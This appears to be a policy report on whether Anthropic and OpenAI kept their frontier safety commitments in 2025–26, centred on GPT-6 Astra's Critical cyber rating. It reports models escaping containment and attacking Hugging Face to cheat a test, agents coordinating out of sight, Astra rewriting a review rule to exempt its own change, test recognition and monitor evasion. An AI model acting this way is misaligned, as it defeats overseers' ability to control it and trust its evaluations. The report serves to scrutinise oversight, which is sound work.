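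Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, though the forecasting group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop its research, so staff can spend the six weeks improving the methods and data for the run before it starts.

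A second measure may provide more time. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but they also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent confirmation. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

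These estimates measure only time, not how well Anthropic uses it. Better protection of the model weights could justify the delay even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later. Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic gives up by waiting or what it gains. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. OpenAI had also slowed its training that autumn, which may have made waiting less of a disadvantage for Anthropic.

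In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice to itself. Whether six weeks qualifies is debatable. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, raised a broader objection in September, after earlier temporary changes of pace, when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

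The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never hold back once it had dropped the pause commitment. But the company decided when to stop, how long to wait and what standard to meet. It said that training the next model required a higher standard of security and alignment than it had in November, but outsiders have no definition of that standard, so they cannot check in January whether Anthropic has met it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". It also proposed that governments be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk.

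### Did Anthropic make acceptance easier?

For Opus 4.6, the policy required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough below the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company thought it had, but its own description of the evidence leaves room for doubt. Because ASL-3 security was already in place, the only further requirement in practice, if Anthropic was wrong, was the affirmative case, and the sabotage report supplied at least part of that. Anthropic broke no procedural rule when it replaced the policy two weeks later, because it had reserved the right to amend the policy and published the new version with reasons.

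Anthropic benefits from version 3.0 mainly in the future. It no longer has to pause if it reaches a higher threshold without security against state attackers, and it no longer has to show that a model has not reached a threshold, which was becoming difficult. Much of this fits the definition of gaming, since a developer that lowers the standard for its own models makes them easier to approve. The additional reports may lead to better decisions, but they do not replace the safeguards the old policy would have required.

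Anthropic's explanation accounts for the rewrite well. The collective problem is real, staff had worked on the new approach for a year, and the company announced the change before it needed to break the old promise, so deception is an unlikely motive. But Anthropic might have kept the old rules if doing so had carried no disadvantage, since avoiding that disadvantage was one of its stated reasons for the change. The explanation is less complete for the AI research threshold, which Anthropic rewrote twice after February. The concept is hard to define, but the company was revising it while building the models that the threshold would apply to.

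## GPT-6 Astra: how OpenAI applied its highest risk level

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still had one for models at Critical, the higher of its two risk levels. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused some of its work, continued the rest under stricter controls and released Astra 27 days later.

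### The Critical level and the promise to halt

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", since a model with these abilities could do serious damage before any customer used it. But when OpenAI last revised the framework, in April 2025, it did not specify those safeguards. Instead it promised, in a passage Nolan quotes, to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. It also intended to update the framework before any model reached Critical, according to Not For Private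 Gain (2026), a group that monitors the promises OpenAI made when it became a public benefit corporation.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The models were searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running on them. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable model that it had not released or named.

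The models were running as about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided this. As early as May, a team at the company had noticed agents exchanging messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests.

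Several outside experts thought the models had already met the Critical definition. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical model and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out that the agents had worked independently for a whole weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if such an attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

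Johnston also acknowledged a gap in the argument. The first condition requires attacks "of all severity levels", and the incident may not have involved the most severe kind. Breaking into a few companies also does not show that a model could attack many critical systems. The incident fits the second condition better, because the models had a broad goal and worked out the attack themselves. Whether they met it depends on how new their strategy was and how well defended their targets were.

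OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It does not separately mention the unnamed model, although that model was more capable than Sol. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unnamed model.

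The company also said later tests indicated that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring about the product but has little bearing on the Critical rule, which applies during development, when those safeguards were not in place.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's tests of it in early August gave similar cause for concern.

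| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Said it was rewriting the framework and had paused some training for two weeks; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
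| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI made its first announcement the day after its staff reached their conclusion. The stricter requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

The two-week pause began after the Hugging Face incident and applied to some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at a task. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that a significant number of projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold on 18 August. The large run that OpenAI restarted ten days later was for future versions of Astra.

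OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws had appeared in the model's training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it found ways through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

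### Did a partial pause meet the pledge?

OpenAI had promised to halt development but never halted all of it. After the two-week pause, it continued with smaller training runs under stricter controls, and from 7 August it stopped only the Astra work that did not meet the new requirements.

One defence is that the pledge did not yet apply, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra was Critical. But in February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. By the same standard, the pledge would have applied to Astra from 7 August.

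A better defence is that OpenAI had to halt development only until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August it listed stricter controls, stopped the work that did not meet them and let the rest continue, which is roughly what the pledge was meant to achieve. Halting all development might have been counterproductive, because that would include training the model to refuse harmful requests.

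But the list of controls is a weak standard because it doesn't specify how well isolated a test environment must be or how often a monitor may miss an attack. OpenAI's announcement on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework for models at this level also suggests that the standards were unfinished. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI restarted its largest run and rated Astra Critical before updating the framework, and so improvised safeguards it had promised to define in advance.

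The order of events helped OpenAI because Astra was still officially a model that might be Critical when the company restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI classified it as Critical four days later, after which a restart would have been much harder to reconcile with its pledge to halt. OpenAI said it put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting, but it has not published them in enough detail for outsiders to compare them with the pledge.

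OpenAI probably did not keep the pledge as worded, although it made sacrifices towards the same end. It is unlikely to be fined for this, because the promise to stop development is not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

### Who decided that the safeguards were enough?

OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, but the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit parent's board oversees their decisions and can stop a release.

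The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. But its members are part-time, and all except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff for this work, and no public details of when and why it had asked for delays.

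The US government reviewed Astra before release and asked for no changes, according to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the review was voluntary and that the government expressly does not treat it as clearance. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, a change it called streamlining. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that this came ahead of a planned stock market listing. The work may continue elsewhere in the company, but it is now harder for outsiders to tell who does it.

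### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something without being asked. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on both dangers.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests despite jailbreaks | 91.5% | 59% |
| Attacked decoy targets | 0% | 56% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 0% | 5% |
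| Tried to get round warnings and other barriers | 19% | 64% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 cases | 73 cases |

The refusal score is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also has filters, account monitoring and tighter limits for users it considers risky, and refusal training would be a weak safeguard without them.

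The decoy test grew out of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test that the models had been trying to cheat on, then planted a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that was outside the assignment. A model that kept failing at the real task could attack the decoy instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half the runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the tasks legitimately. Both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

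The simulated coding tasks covered more ordinary work. OpenAI replayed real requests from its own staff and had another AI model look for misbehaviour. In one of the serious cases, a rule allowed only reviewed code to go live, and Astra rewrote the rule to exempt the change it was working on.

### Does Astra behave better because it recognises tests?

A model may leave a decoy alone because it is keeping to the limits of its task or because it has recognised the decoy. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half its tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 5 per cent of them. If it recognises 95 per cent, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.5 per cent, a twentieth of the rate in real tasks.

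Astra recognises many tests. In the simulated coding tasks, it mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning 9.6 per cent of the time, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which looked for deception and sabotage, found much higher rates. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, it did so in 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days with the model, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

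OpenAI had some evidence that the improvement was not explained by Astra recognising tests. When it excluded every coding task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious cases. In the decoy test, Astra mostly reasoned about whether the task was impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about whether someone had planted the decoy, yet it attacked far more often, which suggests that recognising a test does not always make a model behave well.

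This evidence is limited because it depends on what the models wrote down. Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and it has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI gave it instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time in passages of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might therefore recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows, though nobody has established that it does.

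The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. In some runs it invented identities to win the trust of software developers and get them to accept malicious code. But Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded this, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do against real targets. The institute was still investigating this possibility when OpenAI published the card.

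All this makes OpenAI's case for release somewhat circular. The company admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but was confident in releasing the model because it had respected restrictions better in tests. Yet when reasoning is harder to monitor, it is also harder to tell whether good behaviour in a test is genuine. As another protection, OpenAI monitored actions as well as reasoning. When it told Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's systems, a specialised monitor that saw everything caught nearly all the attempts, but the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes gave them too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

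### What OpenAI changed after the release

OpenAI revised the card several times in September and dated each change, unlike xAI, which had altered the Grok 4 card without saying so. On 9 September, OpenAI identified the behaviour tests it had built after training Astra and added that finding no failures in them did not prove the model reliable elsewhere. It also removed a chart showing how often the models reason about the way they are graded, which it said was to reduce confusion.

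On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the original test wrongly. It also updated some of the behaviour tests and put Astra's new results in an appendix. The change log lists no revision to the Critical rating.

OpenAI added the caution six days after people had started using the model. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's release-day summary, called Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning that Astra often recognises tests. The summary in the revised card refers readers to that limitation.

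### Evidence against a reading of gaming

The Critical rating itself is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra before release, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that result to argue against a Critical rating, since both conditions for Critical require well-defended targets. Instead, it gave more weight to its own experts' findings and became the first developer to announce that one of its models had reached this level.

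OpenAI also published findings that made the release harder to defend, including the higher rate of test recognition and the successful attempts to evade its monitors. It delayed the release while it worked on safeguards, and at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days was delay without knowing when OpenAI had planned to launch.

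OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra as well. How much this counts as evidence depends on why OpenAI did it, because companies also skip a version when a better one is nearly ready.

The pause that began in September is stronger evidence. On 20 September a research model got round the network restrictions in its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

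OpenAI suspended training, testing and all tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a replacement from scratch. This response was closer to the halt promised in the framework than anything OpenAI did in August, although the incident was much less harmful. The incident also showed a serious gap in the requirements that OpenAI had considered good enough to restart training on 28 August.

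### The safety cases of November 2026

During this pause, OpenAI began to describe a different way of deciding whether to train a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

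*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest description of these guidelines outside OpenAI. A safety case must cover how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company keeps the model isolated, and how it monitors what the model does. A colleague who did not help write the case then looks for flaws in the argument and makes a separate estimate of the risk in a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply.

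Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, review the result. Any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on that case.

The dissenting report is a good safeguard against motivated reasoning, and it resembles the internal attack on a safety case that Barrett and colleagues recommended. The individual vetoes also prevent one worried reviewer from being outvoted. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and some are responsible for the research that a veto would stop.

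By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a research job must stop producing output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

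Under the September guidelines, a run would pause if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. That rule would not have ended the run in the September escape, because somebody did acknowledge the alert. The automatic stop is therefore an important addition, but OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown at the time of the escape, and it did not work.

Under the guidelines, the Safety and Security Committee can read the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. OpenAI commits to publishing the results of investigations into serious incidents, including the causes and the changes it has made. It would also tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. The public would therefore learn a good deal about a safety case that failed, but might never see the argument for one that OpenAI accepted.

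### What the partial pause allowed

As worded, the framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI specified some safeguards, paused part of the work and left the promised update to the framework until later. This looks like a breach, though the wording is unclear about when the requirement began to apply and how detailed the safeguards had to be. If the unnamed model in the Hugging Face incident was Critical, the apparent breach began in July.

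The departure allowed OpenAI to keep training on a smaller scale throughout August, restart its largest run on the 28th and release Astra the following week. A full halt until it had rewritten the framework would have delayed all three. That would have been a serious setback, because OpenAI soon reported unprecedented results from a model it had been training since 28 August.

OpenAI says it judged each piece of work by whether it met stricter security requirements. This explains most of what it did, including the partial pause, the delayed release and its willingness to rate Astra Critical at all. A company intent on gaming the rule would have found it easier to keep the model at High. The explanation does not account for the lack of written standards for Critical models. OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level, and it had known since February that its models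 were at the level below. It had not done so, and therefore decided what a Critical model required in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met the requirement.

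## What the cases share and how representative they are

In the GPT-6 Astra case, as in most of the earlier ones, the developer decided what its own rule required while a launch was pending.

| Case | Departure | Rule in force | Did it change what the developer could do? | Developer's explanation | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Card 22 days late | White House and Seoul commitments | Probably not | The release was "experimental" | A newsletter and reporters |
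| GPT-4.1 and Pro versions, 2025–26 | No card of their own | White House commitments, OpenAI's framework | Not for GPT-4.1; possibly for o3-pro and GPT-5.2 Pro | Not a frontier model; same model with more computation | Reporters and outside researchers |
| o1 and GPT-5.5, 2024–26 | Some tests covered a different version | OpenAI's framework | Probably not for o1; GPT-5.5 avoided a delay | Changes were small; a configuration fault | Outside analysts for o1, OpenAI for GPT-5.5 |
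| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, 2025 | Revised one and eight days before a launch | The previous versions | Probably not for o3; possibly for Opus 4 | Clearer and better-aimed rules | The companies, then outside critics |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Card 42 days late, with claims nobody could check | Seoul commitments, a draft framework | Probably not, since its thresholds were only in a draft | It had tested the model; no reason for the delay | Rivals' researchers and reporters |
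| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Safeguards for internal use not applied | OpenAI's framework, enforceable under SB 53 | Yes, internally | The wording was ambiguous | OpenAI, then a watchdog |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Dropped its general commitment to pause | Version 2.2 of the policy | Yes, for future models | One company cannot meet the standard alone | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Partial pause instead of a halt | OpenAI's framework | Yes, it could keep training | Remaining work met stricter controls | OpenAI, then a watchdog |

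### Timing, wording and disclosure

Seven of the eight cases arose around a launch. The exception is Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which staff had been preparing for a year. The timing is more informative for rule changes than for late cards, because a card can only be late relative to a launch. If a company launches a major model every 60 days, a revision on a random date has about a 13 per cent chance of falling in the eight days before a launch, as Anthropic's footnote did, and about a 2 per cent chance of falling on the last day, as OpenAI's new framework did. The launches therefore probably prompted the revisions. But a company also has an honest reason to finish new rules before a launch, because it can then apply them to the new model.

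Developers often read unclear wording in their own favour. Google treated an "experimental" model as not fully released. OpenAI took a narrow view of what counts as a frontier model, a new model and a significant change in capability, and later read its clauses on misalignment and on halting development just as narrowly. xAI treated a programming model as outside its honesty limit. If developers settled such doubts by tossing a coin, all seven readings would favour them less than 1 per cent of the time. But critics rarely complain when a company reads a rule against itself, so a list of disputes would show mostly favourable readings even if developers were even-handed.

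Developers sometimes interpreted a rule to their own disadvantage, as Anthropic did when it applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 and OpenAI did when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and Astra Critical. In all three cases the developer was strict about how dangerous the model might be and more lenient about what the rating required, and a high rating burdens a company less when the company also decides what it requires.

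Outsiders had to notice the missing cards, since companies seldom announce that they have skipped a document. Developers disclosed most of the important departures of 2026, including GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards. But a company can announce a revision without making clear what it changed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. In those eight, a reader could not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes from the explanation. For about half of these, the developer mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction, and it did not mention the rest at all.

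Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. Developers did not clearly identify 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened a commitment. Anthropic made 86 material changes in its 2026 rewrite. It did not mention 27 of them and described 31 only partly, although it had published marked-up copies of smaller revisions. OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision and did not mention 10 of them. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

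These figures depend on judgement. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study, helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks. The models disagreed with Zhu mainly about whether a developer had announced a change fully or partly, so the 30 per cent figure for changes not mentioned at all is more reliable than the 64 per cent figure.

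### Who gets caught

The eight cases are known because a company disclosed something or because a reporter, rival or watchdog complained, so they are not a random sample. OpenAI appears in five of them, partly because it releases many models, writes detailed rules and publishes long cards that critics can compare with those rules. The cases also leave out companies that have no safety framework to break. Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek do not appear in the table. Mistral and Zhipu promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one by the time of a study completed in early 2026, and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

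Chance also affects which problems become known. For example, two researchers found by accident that tests were missing for OpenAI's Pro versions. The table therefore probably overstates how often the most closely watched companies depart from their rules, and misses many problems at companies that few people watch.

### How many cards came out on the day?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many major releases from 2024 to 2026 had a system card on launch day. The developers' own lists are not enough to produce one, because Google DeepMind gives the date of each card's latest revision and Anthropic gives no dates. A partial count, excluding Pro versions, is possible for 17 releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI that were either disputed or closely comparable to those that were.

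| Launch | Card on the day | Card late | No card |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to July 2025 | o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o, Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-4.1 |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.6 | None | None |

Eleven of the 17 releases had a system card on the day of release, including all six in the later period. Late cards are probably over-represented, because most of the releases with late cards are on the list only because someone complained. The improvement is still likely to be real, since Google and xAI each appear in both periods and went from publishing cards late to publishing them promptly.

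Broader surveys measure something different. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card, but only 376 had a section or field on safety. It did not record when the cards appeared, and few of those models are frontier releases. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,493 social impact evaluations that developers had reported on their own models, 87 per cent of them at release. The later reports tended to be more thorough, which fits the innocent explanation that a good report takes time. But the count leaves out evaluations that developers never published.

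There is even less evidence on how often developers test the version they release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that some developers ran their final safety tests on the released version, but for others it found no mention of the subject. Outsiders cannot check such statements. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave customers a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. The problem with o1 could therefore exist at any of these companies without outsiders noticing.

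### What the scorecards measure

Two studies compare developers whether or not anyone has complained about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions, with these four areas weighted equally. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent on one it fully meets, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". The overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

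The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. Its July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including outside testing, whistleblower protection and results on public safety tests. Seven experts graded the companies using public evidence and questionnaire responses from the five that replied. The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

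| Developer | Framework score | AI Safety Index grade | Cases among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 2 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 5 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | F | 1 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | 0 |
| Mistral | No framework | F | 0 |

The two companies with the highest scores have the most cases. That does not mean they behave worse than DeepSeek, which has disclosed much less for critics to examine.

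Neither study can show whether a company does what it says. Stelling and colleagues scored only whether the text of each framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was a good one. xAI shared the highest score for promising to tell the public about risks, although it had released Grok 4 without a card that same year. A company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. The researchers disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

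The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which is more a policy view than a safety practice. One of the graders founded Encode, whose general counsel had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The Institute's grades are useful for comparing how much companies promise and disclose, but weak evidence of how a company behaves when a rule interferes with a launch.

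### Gaming, haste, early rules or honest revision?

Deliberate gaming would be easiest to recognise if a company secretly departed from a rule that would otherwise have stopped it, but no case clearly fits. In the three cases where the departure clearly gave the company more freedom, the company announced what it was doing. Where companies were less open, as with the labelling of o1's results and xAI's edits to the Grok 4 card, no threshold in force is known to have been an obstacle. xAI's draft framework did contain cyber thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded, according to Stelling and colleagues, but xAI left them out of the final version. The missing Pro tests come closest, because a bad result could have prevented a rule-out and outsiders had to discover that the tests were missing, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what they would have shown.

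Zhu finds that developers are quieter about weakening a commitment. This is consistent with hiding bad news, but the people who write the change logs may also be keener to discuss new measures they have designed. Zhu does not infer intent from the pattern.

Haste explains the late cards and the old checkpoints well. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* traces how early outside testers became involved. OpenAI began recruiting them about seven months before it launched GPT-4, and gave them access to GPT-4o about two and a half months before launch. Testing of GPT-4o continued for about six weeks after its public release. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. These periods are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-4 figure counts from recruitment and the GPT-4o figure from access, but they are consistent with complaints from testers that they had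 too little time.

After July 2025, companies began publishing the cards on time even though competition had not eased. That suggests their earlier haste partly reflected their priorities. A company that can build a frontier model can usually find the staff to finish a report if it wants to. California's law may have helped in 2026, but the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were published promptly before it took effect.

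A third explanation is that developers wrote their rules before they understood the problem. This fits OpenAI's untestable condition about autonomy, Anthropic's threshold for AI research, and system cards designed for a single model with a single setting. Testing has also become harder since companies wrote many of these rules. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

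Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that immature science can excuse a vague threshold, but not the lack of anyone independent to decide what it means. A company that copied the best practice in the industry would still score only 39 per cent on analysing risk, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. The same company would score 75 per cent on governance, but the median is 20 per cent. Banking and aviation have used methods such as internal audit and a senior risk officer for decades, and most AI developers have not adopted them.

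The AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) provide a test of honest revision, since they require a company to publish a change and its reasons. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite does well on reasons and timing but less well on identifying what changed. xAI's revisions fail because it explained none of them. A company that revises honestly should also sometimes make its rules stricter, and some do. In its latest revision, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, by Zhu's count. In the previous one, it weakened its commitments overall. Among other changes, it removed the number from a threshold for AI research, while the announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

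For most of the cases, a mix of haste, early rules and honest revision is a more convincing explanation than a plan to deceive. For Anthropic's 2025 footnote and xAI's removal of an unfavourable finding, gaming is about as convincing. Early rules explain why the wording was unclear and haste explains why nobody had fixed it before a launch, but neither explains why companies so often chose the reading that required less of them. How the cases were selected may explain some of that pattern. The rest requires only that the people who decide what a rule means also want to launch, which can amount to gaming even if nobody intends it.

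## How developers might behave under binding approval

Binding approval would move the final decision from people who want to launch the model to a regulator that gains nothing from the launch, but the developer would still write the application.

### What a power of refusal changes

Developers would gain more from flattering evidence under binding approval than they do now. A refusal could delay a developer by months while it fixed the problem, repeated the tests and waited for a second review, and rivals with approved models could take its customers. If the rule covered training as well as release, expensive computers might also stand idle. In most of the cases from 2024 to 2026, by contrast, an unfavourable result would have meant embarrassment or extra safeguards, and the company decided how much of either to accept.

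Developers would also risk more by making false statements under binding approval. A regulator could run its own tests on its own copy of the model, and a false statement could lead to a fine, the prosecution of a manager or the loss of approval for a model already on sale. Several employees would usually know that the statement was false, and any of them could report it.

Binding approval would increase legal risk mainly for developers that lie. Test records can show that a reported score is false, but a developer can legally argue that an unclear rule does not apply or ask for a quicker review. Binding approval would therefore probably reduce false statements and increase disputes over definitions and timing.

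### What a shortcut would be worth

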